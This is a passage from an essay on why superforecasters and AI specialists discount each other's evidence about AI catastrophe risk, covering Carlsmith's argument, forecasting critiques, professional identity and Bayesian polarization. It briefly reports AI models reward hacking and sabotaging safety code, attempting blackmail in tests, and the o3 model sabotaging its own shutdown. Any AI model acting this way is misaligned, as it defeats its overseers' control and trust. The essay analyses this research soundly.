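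Another Anthropic experiment, from November 2025, is closer to goal misgeneralization. Researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating worked. It learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to misbehave in unrelated ways, and tried to sabotage code for a safety research project in 12% of runs. Training can thus produce motives that nobody intended. In this case, a fairly simple change, telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, prevented most of the other misbehaviour, though the model still cheated.

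These results make it harder to dismiss Carlsmith's premise about safe systems as purely theoretical. They are much weaker evidence for his later premises, because a model that attempts blackmail in a test is still far from able to defeat everyone trying to stop it.

### Long chains of reasoning

Carlsmith's calculation already accounts for the sceptics' point about arguments with many steps. He multiplied the probabilities of six premises, and although most of them look quite likely, the result is only 5%. He also pointed out that listing many premises can make an estimate too low, because people are reluctant to put any step near 100% and may forget how much the truth of one premise should raise their confidence in the next. The 5% also excludes catastrophes that do not follow his six steps, for which he would have added a percentage point or two.

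In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates argues that the usual estimates are too high because they ignore how uncertain each step is. He puts the risk at about 1.6%. Suppose there are two steps, each either 10% or 70% likely, and nobody knows which. The average for each step is 40%, so multiplying gives 16%. But the four possible combinations give 1%, 7%, 7% and 49%, and three of those are well below 16%. The risk could well be small, then, even though the average is high. Someone who has to make a single bet should still use the average, because the one bad combination is so much worse than the others.

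A harder objection to answer is that people have often been wrong when they reasoned this way without being able to check each step. Carlsmith shared this doubt, sensing that detailed visions of the future are generally wrong, often for reasons nobody discussed. He also noted that most of the people he talked to about AI risk were already worried about it. He tried to adjust his numbers for both problems, but had no way to measure how large the adjustment should be.

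### Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that nobody has a sound basis for such numbers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to similar past cases or to a reliable theory. Forecasters of asteroid impacts can do both, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and physics helps them estimate how big an asteroid would have to be to cause a global disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor see no similar cases or reliable theory for AI, so they regard the estimates as guesses.

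Track records are little help with rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the exact probability of every event, except that one never gives a forecast below 1%. Their forecasts would differ on only about one question in a hundred, and by a tiny amount. A judge would need around a trillion forecasts with the Brier score, or a hundred million with another common scoring rule, to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would come out ahead.

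Narayanan and Kapoor criticise both groups. They agree with the worried specialists that we can learn almost nothing from past extinctions and industrial revolutions about whether people will lose control of AI, and with the sceptics that theory cannot make up for the missing evidence. If they had to choose, they would trust superforecasters over AI specialists, because research has found that trained forecasters usually do better than experts in a field. The 25-year forecasts about nuclear weapons and borders suggest that this advantage may depend on the field.

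They conclude that governments should not use these estimates as grounds for restricting AI development, and should prefer policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) also finds little empirical evidence behind estimates of AI catastrophe. Lohn accepts, however, that expert guesses may be the best evidence available, and recommends supplementing them with other ways of expressing uncertainty.

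Carlsmith's answer to this kind of criticism was that governments and companies act on assumptions about how dangerous AI is whether or not anyone writes down a number, and a number at least makes it clear where people disagree. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay questioned how they could be confident that restricting AI would increase the risk, as they claim, if nobody can estimate it. The essay's criticism is a good reason not to treat 5% as a measurement, but it doesn't justify assuming the risk is zero.

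### What the specialists have predicted so far

Worried specialists can also answer Hanson's demand for a track record by pointing to the progress of AI. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI reported that language models' errors in predicting text fell along a smooth curve as the models and their training data grew. Anyone who extended the curve had reason to expect much better models, while someone judging by how often AI researchers had kept their promises since Herbert Simon's time would have expected another disappointment.

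But extending a curve does not require a theory of why it slopes, so this is partly a success for the outside view. Carlsmith's theory has had a smaller success. In 2021 he listed things that a power-seeking system might do, including resisting shutdown and deceiving people about its goals. Researchers have since produced some of this behaviour in tests, though they were looking for it and designed situations in which it was likely to appear.

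Theories about AI have been less accurate about how it would develop. In 2008 Yudkowsky expected a single system to improve itself and quickly pull far ahead of the rest, while Hanson expected people to copy human brains into computers first. Neither gave much weight to large neural networks that learn from human writing, which several competing companies went on to build. A sudden jump in capability may still happen, but so far Yudkowsky has been more accurate about how capable AI would become than about how it would be developed.

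Being right about capabilities also supports only the first part of Carlsmith's argument. If the chance that people can build such systems rises from 65% to 100%, his 5% estimate becomes about 8%. If strong incentives to build them are certain as well, it becomes about 10%. To reach a much higher estimate, a specialist has to be more pessimistic than Carlsmith originally was about whether engineers can stop these systems from seeking power, or about whether people would contain the damage in time.

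## The case that professional identity drives the discounting

Superforecasters and AI specialists may give each other's evidence little weight partly because they would lose standing among their colleagues if they accepted it. Research on political partisans, clinical psychologists and scientists makes this plausible, and both groups have the kind of training and community that can make a method part of someone's identity. But nobody seems to have tested this explanation on these two groups, and much of the research also fits the simpler explanation that people judge new evidence by what they already believe.

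### Identity-protective cognition

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, studies why Americans disagree about scientific facts even when good evidence is easy to find. He attributes this to identity-protective cognition, which means judging evidence in ways that protect one's standing in a group. *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017) explains why this can make sense for an individual. If a woman is wrong about climate change, the mistake does her almost no harm, because her own votes and purchases are too small to affect the climate. But if she disagrees with her friends and colleagues about it, she may lose their trust or even her job. She therefore has a reason to believe what they believe, though a country in which everyone does this will have trouble agreeing on the facts.

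Forecasts about 2100 create a similar incentive, since colleagues can approve or disapprove long before any result is due. But Kahan and colleagues think the conditions for identity-protective cognition are rare. Americans do not divide by party over whether antibiotics work, because nobody treats that belief as a sign of which side someone is on. The explanation applies to AI only if people treat beliefs about AI risk, or about how to forecast it, as signs of which group someone belongs to.

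They don't have to think of themselves in those terms. In the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight*, Kahan doubted that many people define themselves by an ideological group, and emphasized instead whom they have ties with and what values they share. An AI safety researcher may never have seen herself as a defender of mechanistic arguments, which infer an outcome from how AI systems are built, trained or motivated. It would be enough that her colleagues find these arguments convincing and would think less of her if she did not.

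Kahan and colleagues tested the idea on 1,111 American adults. Some of them saw the results of an invented trial of a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

Of the 298 people who used the cream, 75% got better, compared with 84% of the 128 who did not use it, so the cream did harm. Many people conclude that it works because, instead of comparing rates, they compare the 223 users who got better with the 75 who did not, or with the 107 non-users who got better. Other participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped. The rest saw a version about crime in cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns.

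Of all participants, 59% got the problem wrong. Among the most numerate tenth, 75% gave the right answer about the cream but only 57% did about the handgun ban. On the ban, highly numerate people whose politics fitted the correct answer were 45 percentage points (±14) more likely to find it than those whose politics conflicted with it. Among less numerate people, the gap was only 25 points (±10). The parties did not differ meaningfully on the cream. Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people did the harder calculation when the easy answer was unwelcome, and otherwise accepted the easy answer.

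If this also happens with AI, the skill of superforecasters and specialists would not protect them, and might even make them better at finding fault with the other side. That would help explain why the five million words they wrote in the XPT changed so few minds.

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that experiments of this type often cannot show that political loyalty caused the result. Researchers can randomly assign whether people see crime rise or fall, but not what they believed beforehand, and Democrats are more likely than Republicans to believe that gun control reduces crime. A Democrat who sees numbers that seem to show the opposite has some reason to suspect that she misread them and to look again, but so would someone with the same belief and no interest in either party. *How does your identity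 influence what you believe*, a podcast interview with Tappin, calls this alternative explanation "plain old boring prior beliefs".

The finding about numeracy is also in doubt. In 2023 Tappin, Rand and Michael Stagnaro reported no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large probability sample of Americans.

Professional identity may still contribute to the discounting, but showing that it does requires stronger evidence. Superforecasters and AI specialists came to the XPT with very different beliefs about AI, so each group would have judged the other's evidence more harshly even if no one was protecting their professional standing.

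### Conclusions and methods

Kahan's participants seemed to be defending a conclusion about guns rather than a method of reasoning, since equally numerate people with the same politics did better or worse depending on whether the correct answer suited them. The claim about superforecasters and AI specialists is usually that they have a methodological identity, meaning that a way of reasoning is part of who they are professionally and they would lose standing or self-respect if they gave it up.

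Attachment to a conclusion and attachment to a method can lead to opposite behaviour. A superforecaster might put the chance of extinction by AI at 0.4% and then be shown a well-constructed reference class that implies 5%. If she is attached to her estimate, she will look for flaws in the reference class. If she is attached to the outside view, she may raise her estimate at once and feel that she has done what a good forecaster does. An engineer might instead show her a detailed argument, based on how neural networks learn, that the risk is close to zero. She would welcome it if she were attached to her estimate, but distrust it if she were attached to the outside view.

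Someone can also be attached to both a method and a conclusion, and the two attachments are hard to tell apart in this dispute because each group's preferred method tends to support its preferred conclusion. Specialists mostly offer superforecasters mechanistic arguments for danger, and superforecasters mostly offer specialists base rates for safety. Either attachment gives people a reason to reject the other group's arguments.

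A profession also rewards different things than a political party does. Scientists can make a career by showing that their colleagues were wrong, and forecasters can win tournaments by disagreeing with the crowd. If a group rewards correction, its members might have to change their minds to protect their standing.

### How forecasters could come to identify with a method

The Good Judgment Project chose its superforecasters from among many volunteers and gave them a title and places in elite teams. Good Judgment Inc., a company that grew out of the project, now sells superforecasters' predictions, so the title is also worth money to some of them. A biologist can point to a degree or a discovery, but a superforecaster's claim to be worth consulting on AI rests almost entirely on a record of accurate forecasts about other subjects. If that record meant little for the most important questions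 about AI, the title would also mean little for those questions.

Superforecasters also seem to regard tournaments as their kind of work. In the XPT, 19% of the superforecasters dropped out, compared with 51% of the experts. The experts may have had less time, but someone who spends months of evenings on unpaid or modestly paid forecasting probably thinks of it as more than a job.

In their 2015 book about superforecasters, Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner listed ten commandments for people who want to become one. The third is to balance the inside view and the outside view, and an eleventh is not to treat the commandments as commandments. A superforecaster who refuses to consider how AI systems work is therefore departing from the group's published advice, and that advice is not good evidence of a methodological identity based on starting from base rates and ignoring theories.

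Tetlock and Gardner also praised forecasters for treating their beliefs as hypotheses to test, and the best forecasters in the tournament revised their estimates often. A superforecaster can therefore gain standing by changing an estimate, if she uses the approved method. This should make her less loyal to her conclusions but not much less loyal to the method. She could also feel open-minded, with some justification, without ever taking an argument about machines' goals seriously enough to change her estimate by more than a fraction of a percentage point.

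However, superforecasters probably face less social pressure than full-time researchers. Many have other careers, so losing the respect of fellow forecasters might hurt, but few would have to find new work because of it.

### How AI safety researchers could do the same

Working on AI safety can shape more of a person's life. Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, argue that several overlapping communities have merged into one with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. The largest influences were effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good, and longtermism, the view that people should give great weight to the far future. The researchers studied how the community sustains itself through web forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions.

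Ahmed and colleagues begin with an imaginary computer science student who worries about the ethics of what she is learning to build. She joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI, and starts following online debates. She decides to work on reducing the risk and joins a company that builds language models. One community has now given her a reading list, a profession, colleagues and a way of doing good. Ahmed and colleagues think this community's culture fuses moral convictions with factual claims. If someone in her position decided that the arguments for catastrophe were weak, she would have to change her forecast, and she might also have to question her career and her way of doing good.

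Technical training could attach an AI specialist to a particular method. She has spent years learning how engineers train neural networks and how those networks go wrong. A mechanistic argument uses that knowledge, while an argument from the history of technology uses hardly any of it. If the historical argument is enough, a well-read outsider can forecast AI risk about as well as she can.

Money and friendship may add to the pressure. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field in which a small circle of donors, most of them tied to effective altruism, pays for much of the research and training. The largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. It is also Transformer's main funder. Many researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area have close friends or partners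 in the same offices. Researchers need the trust of existing members to join the AI Alignment Forum, one of the field's main discussion sites, and a job in AI alignment is not enough. When David Krueger, an AI professor, asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in academic venues, a common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) similarly warns, in summarising the work of Ahmed and colleagues, of a heavy reliance on trust and reputation and a risk that everyone comes to think alike.

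Some scientists think this has already affected research. Transformer quotes a group who compared studies of scheming, in which an AI system hides its real aims, with attempts fifty years ago to teach apes language. The ape researchers wanted to find language and read too much into what they saw. The critics noted that a small, overlapping set of authors had written most of the papers claiming to find scheming, and that people worried about AI might be prone to over-interpret such behaviour. The warning is reasonable, but they did not measure the bias. Specialists also correct one another. For example, researchers at Google DeepMind traced the o3 model's sabotage of its own shutdown to conflicting instructions.

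The evidence that AI safety is a separate field is stronger than the evidence that its members are protecting anything. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025. Of the collaborations that involved a safety researcher, 73.5% were with other safety researchers. The equivalent figure for AI ethics researchers, who study harms such as discrimination by existing systems, was 68.2%. Researchers usually write papers with people who work on the same subject, so most specialities would probably have similar figures. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints and forum posts, where much of the argument about AI risk takes place, and did not study forecasters.

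Selection could produce the same pattern without any social pressure. People who find the arguments for AI risk convincing are more likely to join the field, and people who are comfortable with base rates are probably more likely to do well in forecasting tournaments. Members of each group would then agree with one another from the start. The donors have not insisted on agreement either, since Open Philanthropy paid for the 2023 collaboration, which included eleven sceptics. Nine of them were superforecasters, according to Rosenberg and colleagues.

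All this concerns people who work on AI safety, but the XPT's pool of AI specialists was wider. Someone who designs chips or recommendation systems may not have read any of these books or know any of these donors.

### Clinicians and statistical prediction

The best-documented case of a profession resisting a rival method comes from psychology. A clinician can predict whether a patient will recover or a prisoner will reoffend by reading the file and forming a judgement, or by putting the facts into a formula that weighs them the same way every time. The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies comparing the two methods in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. The formula did at least as well in essentially all of them.

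In a 1943 study, counsellors predicted the grades of first-year university students from an interview with each student, an eight-page form about the student's life, and the results of several tests. An equation that used two numbers, an aptitude score and school grades, did about as well as the counsellors for women and better for men.

Four decades later, *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) counted 136 studies, on subjects that included college grades, cancer recovery and business failure. The formula did clearly better than the experts in 64, about as well in 64, and clearly worse in 8. In most of the studies, the experts had all of the formula's information and more. The full analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), put the formulas'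 advantage at about 10% on average, which is modest, but formulas are also cheaper. Grove and Lloyd wrote in *Meehl's contribution to clinical versus statistical prediction* that Meehl's conclusion had held up for half a century.

Most clinicians carried on as before. Grove and Meehl suggested six reasons for this, and most may have a counterpart in the dispute over AI.

| Why clinicians resisted formulas | Possible counterpart among AI specialists |
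|---|---|
| Fear of losing their jobs | Fear of losing funding or influence |
| A self-image that depends on the value of their skills | The same |
| Attachment to their theories | Attachment to theories of how AI systems acquire goals |
| A belief that statistics dehumanise patients | None that is obvious |
| Dislike of computers outdoing people | None that is obvious |
| Poor education in scientific evidence | Little knowledge of research on forecasting |

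The second and third reasons are close to methodological identity. Grove and Meehl compared the clinicians to senior lawyers who learn that their assistants predict a court's decisions as well as the lawyers do. Such lawyers would be unhappy even if their jobs were safe.

But Grove and Meehl thought that poor education was "probably the biggest single factor", and pointed out that it involves no feeling of threat. Many clinicians had never heard of the controversy. So even the critics most frustrated with the profession did not think identity was the main cause. They based their ranking on judgement and did not measure how much each reason mattered.

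They also described how defenders of clinical judgement conceded points without changing their position. When told that clinicians do no better than the formula, a defender says that some clinicians are better than others. When told that even the best do not beat it, he says they need feedback on their mistakes. When told that feedback helps little, he says it was the wrong kind. Each reply is reasonable, but together they ensure that no result ever counts against clinical judgement.

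Meehl's contrast between formulas and clinicians does not fit superforecasters and AI specialists that well, though superforecasters might like to see themselves as the formula. He distinguished two ways of combining evidence, not two kinds of evidence. A formula can include a psychiatrist's impressions, and a clinician can weigh statistics in her head. A superforecaster who chooses a reference class and then adjusts the base rate by judgement is also combining evidence in her head, so the 136 studies give no reason to prefer her judgement to the specialist's.

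Specialists can appeal to an exception that Meehl himself described. Suppose a formula predicts with 84% confidence that a certain professor will go to the cinema on Friday, but then someone learns that he has broken his leg and is in a hip cast. Anyone sensible would ignore the formula. Worried specialists think AI is like the broken leg, a new fact that makes the record of past technologies irrelevant.

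Grove and Meehl accepted the broken-leg exception because both the injury and its effect were almost certain. They suspected that clinicians saw such exceptions far too often, and argued that if the exceptions had usually been right, clinicians would have beaten the formulas overall. They admitted that this did not quite follow, because clinicians' other mistakes could have hidden the benefit of some good exceptions, and they knew of no study that had checked.

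They also said that predicting accurately from a causal theory requires a fairly complete and well-supported theory, access to its variables, and instruments that measure them accurately. They thought no social science had any of these. AI specialists can measure a great deal about their systems, but they have no complete theory of what goals training will produce, so by this standard they should not expect much accuracy. The statistical method needs past cases with known outcomes, and there are none for AI catastrophe.

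### Scientists and political experts

Scientists also rate a study as better when its results agree with what they believe. *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, published by the psychologist Jonathan Koehler in 1993, reports two experiments that found this effect. In one, Koehler gave science graduate students background material that led them to favour one side of an invented scientific issue, then asked them to judge research reports about it. In the other, he sent reports about extrasensory perception to parapsychologists and sceptics. The effect was larger for overall judgements, such as how good the methods were, than for specific ones, such as whether the researchers had assigned people to groups properly.

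Parapsychologists have a profession to defend, so their ratings fit the identity explanation well. It doesn't explain the students' ratings well, because the students favoured results that matched their beliefs even though Koehler had made up the issue and they had no career, friends or reputation tied to it. A belief alone is apparently enough to cause this favouritism. Koehler added that some of it may be defensible, because a surprising result is more likely than an expected one to come from a flawed study.

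Koehler studied how people treat other people's evidence. Tetlock looked at how experts treat their own failures, in the research behind *Expert Political Judgment*. He had recorded his experts' forecasts and, in some cases, how much each outcome ought to change their minds. When events went against them, many changed their minds less than they had said they would. He catalogued seven defences:

- The conditions for the forecast never came about.
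- Something nobody could have foreseen got in the way.
- It almost happened.
- It has not happened yet, but it will.
- Politics is too unpredictable for one failure to mean much.
- It was the better mistake to make.
- Unlikely things sometimes happen.

Any of these defences may be true. Separatists in Quebec lost the 1995 referendum by about one percentage point, so an expert who had predicted the break-up of Canada could fairly say that it almost happened. But Tetlock was suspicious because experts whose forecasts came true seldom said that they had almost been wrong. Experts who relied on one big theory, whom he called hedgehogs, defended themselves the most.

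Both sides of the AI dispute could use the defences on the list. If a specialist predicts disaster by a certain year and the year passes without one, they can say the timing was off. A superforecaster who gave catastrophe a 2% chance can respond to one by saying that unlikely things sometimes happen, and that defence would be hard to fault.

### Why AI risk is a harder case

Grove and Meehl knew that explaining people's views by their motives can be an unfair way to win an argument. They thought it was justified here because they had first answered seventeen objections to statistical prediction on the merits. Clinicians' refusal to use formulas was puzzling only because studies had shown that formulas predicted as well as clinicians or better.

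No scored outcome yet shows which method is right about AI catastrophe. If AI specialists are correct that past technologies are a poor guide, their refusal to start from base rates needs no psychological explanation. The same is true of superforecasters' distrust of long causal arguments if those arguments are unreliable. The identity explanation is strongest when people reject a method that works, and both groups can say that nobody has yet shown them one.

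Professional identity can also have more influence when forecasts can't be scored. A clinician who tallied her predictions could have learned within a couple of years that a formula did better. A forecaster of catastrophe in 2100 will get no such correction, while colleagues will go on rewarding or punishing her views. So identity may well matter more in forecasts of AI risk than in predictions about parole or college grades, and it is also much harder to detect.

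In other respects, the pressure is weaker than it is for clinicians. Superforecasters are not about to take over AI specialists' jobs. The participants in both FRI projects had also agreed to spend months examining the other side's views, which few partisans or clinicians would volunteer to do. The people who felt most threatened may have chosen not to take part.

### What the identity explanation predicts

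There seems to be no published study that directly tests the identity explanation on superforecasters and AI specialists. It does make predictions that someone could test, and the most distinctive is that people will reject the rival method even when it supports their own conclusion. A researcher could adapt Kahan's design by writing four short arguments about AI, equal in length and quality, and asking each participant to rate one chosen at random. For a superforecaster who thinks the risk is low, loyalty to a conclusion and loyalty to a method lead to different ratings:

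| Argument | Rating if she is defending her conclusion | Rating if she is defending her method |
|---|---|---|
| Base rates suggest AI is safe | High | High |
| Base rates suggest AI is dangerous | Low | High |
| The way AI works suggests it is safe | High | Low |
| The way AI works suggests it is dangerous | Low | Low |

The two middle rows are the informative ones. Some specialists already accept an argument from past cases when it points to danger. The concerned group in the 2023 collaboration, for example, cited what happened to other animals when humans arrived. That looks more like attachment to a conclusion than to a method, though the group may have judged this reference class better than the alternatives.

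The experiment can separate loyalty to a method from loyalty to a conclusion, but even a clear result in the last column would not separate loyalty from honest judgement. A superforecaster who has no pride at stake, but has concluded from experience that base rates are more reliable, would give exactly the same ratings.

If professional identity drives the discounting, people should also trust converts only from their own side. If a respected superforecaster came to fear AI, other superforecasters should take her seriously, while an AI specialist who gave the same reasons would hardly move them. Participants in the 2023 collaboration did expect to learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds, according to Rosenberg and colleagues, but people also have good reasons to listen to colleagues whose judgement they know. A fair test would describe two converts with the same track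 record and arguments who differ only in the group they came from.

If professional identity drives the discounting, people with more standing to lose should also be more reluctant to change their views. Superforecasters who earn money from the title should be less willing to abandon base rates than those who gave up forecasting years ago. Safety researchers who depend on donors worried about AI should be less willing to accept a low estimate than tenured professors who could switch subjects. Simple comparisons like these would be hard to interpret, because people with more standing have usually thought about the question for longer and may have better reasons for their views.

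A researcher could get round this by varying whether participants' reputations are at stake. Half would rate the four arguments anonymously, and the other half would know that their colleagues would see their names beside their ratings. If people are protecting their reputations, the named group should be harder on the rival method. If the anonymous group is just as hard on it, fear of what colleagues will think is not the reason, though pride in their own way of thinking still could be.

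## The case that different starting points and sources explain it

Superforecasters and AI specialists might discount each other's evidence just as heavily even if they had no professional pride at stake, because people who start from very different probabilities and trust different sources can reason honestly and still disagree widely for a long time. But this explanation can excuse too much, since almost any stubbornness looks rational if people may choose their own starting points.

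### The same evidence from different starting points

Bayes' rule, the calculation behind the example of the coastguard arrests, says how far new evidence should move an estimate:

odds after = likelihood ratio × odds before

Suppose researchers publish a result that two people agree is ten times as probable if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it will not. The first person starts with a 0.1% probability of catastrophe, or odds of 1 to 999, and moves to 10 to 999, which is about 1%. The second starts at 25%, or odds of 1 to 3, and moves to 10 to 3, which is about 77%. Both multiplied their odds by ten, but the first person's estimate rose by less than one percentage point and the second's by 52, so an onlooker might wrongly call the first person closed-minded.

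Further independent results of the same strength would move them like this:

| Results so far | Started at 0.1% | Started at 25% | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 25% | 25 |
| 1 | 1% | 77% | 76 |
| 2 | 9% | 97% | 88 |
| 3 | 50% | 99.7% | 50 |
| 4 | 91% | 99.97% | 9 |

The gap more than triples before it closes, even though the two agree about every piece of evidence. A few months of argument that produced one or two such results could easily look like a failure to communicate.

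A low starting point doesn't justify every small update. Someone who accepts that a result should raise the odds tenfold but moves only from 0.1% to 0.12% is being stubborn. Nor does it explain why the superforecasters' median in the XPT fell slightly. They may have expected a stronger case from the specialists than the one they heard, which would be a fair reason to lower their estimates.

The economist Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people must agree if they have the same priors and know each other's current estimates and rationality. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes this theorem and adds that the assumption of identical priors is doubtful in practice. That assumption certainly fails if one person starts from 3,000 centuries of human survival and another from what happened to mammoths, so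 the theorem does not rule out a lasting disagreement between them.

Bayes' rule does not determine where the starting points of 0.1% and 25% should come from. A person may have worked hers out from past cases or picked it up from colleagues, and the rule applies the same way to both. Professional identity could therefore still have shaped the starting points, even if everyone updated perfectly afterwards.

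### When a warning is no evidence

Some superforecasters may give little weight to AI safety researchers' warnings because they think the researchers would probably issue them even if the danger were not real. Suppose a forecaster believes that these researchers would warn of catastrophe with a probability of 95% if the danger were real and 90% if it were not. Their warning then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, and should raise her probability that the danger is real from 1% to 1.05%. Another forecaster who also starts at 1%, but thinks the probability of a false alarm is only 10%, should go to almost 9%.

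An AI specialist can discount superforecasters for the same reason. If superforecasters would give a low probability to any disaster that has never happened, their low probability for an AI disaster is little evidence that AI is safe.

This discounting applies to what people believe, and much less to evidence that others can check. A researcher's worry may be worth a factor of 1.06, but everyone can read the same emails in which a model attempted blackmail. Readers still need to know how hard the researchers looked. If a harmless model has a 1% chance of doing something alarming in any one test, researchers who run 300 independent tests have a 95% chance of finding at least one example to publish.

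### How the same evidence can push people apart

Two people can even rationally change their beliefs in opposite directions after seeing the same thing. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) gives the example of Alice and Bob, who glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Both see that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that he is the stronger player, while Bob thinks Jones is playing white and concludes the reverse. Although they agree about the position on the board, their different background beliefs about who is playing white make it evidence for opposite conclusions.

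Jern and colleagues applied this idea to a 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two invented studies, one finding that it deterred crime and the other that it did not. Both sides became surer of what they already thought, which psychologists have often treated as irrational. In the model, Alice is 80% sure that the death penalty deters crime, but thinks there is only a 20% chance that most experts believe it does. Bob is 20% sure that it deters crime, but thinks there is an 80% chance that most experts believe it does. Both assume that each study has a 90% chance of getting the right answer if the experts' consensus is right, but only a 50% chance if the consensus is wrong, because of the researchers' bias.

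Two studies will then contradict each other 18% of the time if the experts are right and 50% of the time if they are wrong. A contradiction is therefore evidence that the experts are wrong. Alice and Bob each believe that the experts disagree with them, so a contradiction raises Alice's probability from 80% to about 88% and lowers Bob's from 20% to about 12%.

The same could happen to a safety researcher who thinks the AI industry is complacent and a forecaster who thinks alarmists write most of the research on AI risk. Both could read the same two papers, one alarming and one reassuring, and become more confident in their own views. But Alice and Bob cannot both be right about what most experts believe, and they could find out who is wrong from a survey. If they knew the result and kept reasoning as before, they would no longer be rational under the model.

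In a 1991 experiment closer to the dispute about AI, the psychologist Scott Plous gave supporters and opponents of nuclear power the same description of a real breakdown that engineers had safely contained. Both groups became more certain of their views on nuclear safety. Jern and colleagues suggest that the supporters expected breakdowns and cared whether the safeguards worked, while the opponents took any breakdown as a sign of danger. People can likewise read the blackmail experiment as a safeguard working, because researchers caught the behaviour in a test, or as a sign of danger, because a model that people were already using attempted blackmail at all.

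These are possible explanations, and Jern and colleagues do not claim that the participants really reasoned this way. In their own experiment, people made a medical diagnosis from two conflicting test results. In one version, 63% became less certain when that was the rational response, and 43% became more certain when that was the rational response. In another version, when people should have become more certain, the most common response was to become less certain. People were more likely to polarize when they should, but many did not follow the rule.

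### Where the defence becomes circular

In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, the philosopher Thomas Kelly distinguishes two ways of resisting an unwelcome argument. In his example, Socrates tries to convince the sceptical Cebes that people have immortal souls. Cebes might reply that the conclusion is false, so the argument must be flawed, and stop there. Or his suspicion might make him read more closely until he finds a real flaw. Kelly thinks the first response is generally illegitimate and the second is fine, because a real flaw is a good reason to reject the argument whatever made Cebes look for it. He similarly defends looking harder for other explanations of unwelcome data, since scientists do this whenever a result contradicts an accepted theory. By this standard, a sceptic who tried to explain away the o3 model's sabotage of its own shutdown, and found that its instructions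 conflicted, would have done nothing wrong.

Kelly objects that the first response lets the order in which evidence arrives determine what people conclude. Two people might read the same two reports, one alarming and one reassuring, in opposite orders. If each believes the first report they read and discounts the second for conflicting with it, they end up with opposite views despite having the same evidence. Kelly thinks this cannot be reasonable. Bayes' rule avoids the problem, because multiplying the prior odds by two likelihood ratios gives the same answer in either order.

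People can easily make this mistake when judging how far to trust a source. Suppose a sceptic at 1% and a worried person at 25% both think there is a 50% chance that a research group is reliable, warning of every real danger and no others, and a 50% chance that it is alarmist and always warns. The group then issues a warning about AI. A warning was certain if the danger is real and had a 50% chance if it is not, so the likelihood ratio is 2.

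| | Sceptic | Worried person |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of danger before the warning | 1% | 25% |
| Chance of danger after it | 2% | 40% |
| Trust in the group before the warning | 50% | 50% |
| Trust in the group after it | 1% | 20% |

The worried person and the sceptic have both reasoned correctly, and the worried person now trusts the group twenty times as much. Something similar may have happened to the students in Koehler's experiment, who rated studies more highly when the results agreed with their beliefs.

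The sceptic makes a mistake if she then discounts the same warning again because she now considers the group untrustworthy. With her trust at 1%, the warning has a likelihood ratio of about 1.01, and her estimate drops back to her starting point of 1%. She has counted that low starting point twice, once in judging the danger and again in dismissing the evidence for it.

Being able to predict which way one's own opinion will move is another sign of trouble. Under standard Bayesian rules, today's estimate must equal the average of tomorrow's possible estimates, weighted by how likely each is. A forecaster at 1% might expect a new experiment to have a 10% chance of raising her estimate to 5.5% and a 90% chance of lowering it to 0.5%, which averages 1%. If no result could raise her estimate, none should lower it. Jern and colleagues describe a gambler who grows surer that a roulette wheel favours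 red whether the ball lands on red, black or green. The philosopher Kevin Dorst argues in *Rational Polarization* that predictable polarization can sometimes be rational, but his argument requires rejecting the standard Bayesian assumptions.

Even people who avoid these mistakes have a reason to be less confident. Someone who has spent years examining the other side's arguments closely and her own side's casually will know of far more flaws in the other side's. Kelly thinks that once she learns of this tendency, she should lower her confidence in the views she has held longest. A superforecaster who can list ten objections to Carlsmith's argument and none to her own reference class is in this position, as is a specialist with the opposite list.

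### Two chains of steps

The groups may also disagree about what happens by default. Take a forecaster who thinks that AI will cause extinction only if four things all go wrong, and gives each a 30% chance given the ones before it. Her estimate is

0.3⁴ = 0.8%

A specialist thinks that humanity will survive only if four safeguards all work, and gives each an 80% chance given that the earlier ones worked. His estimate of survival is

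0.8⁴ = 41%

This leaves a 59% chance of extinction, more than seventy times the forecaster's figure. Yet he is more optimistic than she is about every step, since he gives each safeguard only a 20% chance of failing.

Superforecasters and AI specialists could agree on each safeguard's chance of failing and still disagree about the risk of extinction, because they assume different things about what happens when a single safeguard fails. If four independent safeguards each have a 20% chance of failing, and extinction requires all of them to fail, the risk is 0.16%. If any one failure is enough, the risk is 59%.

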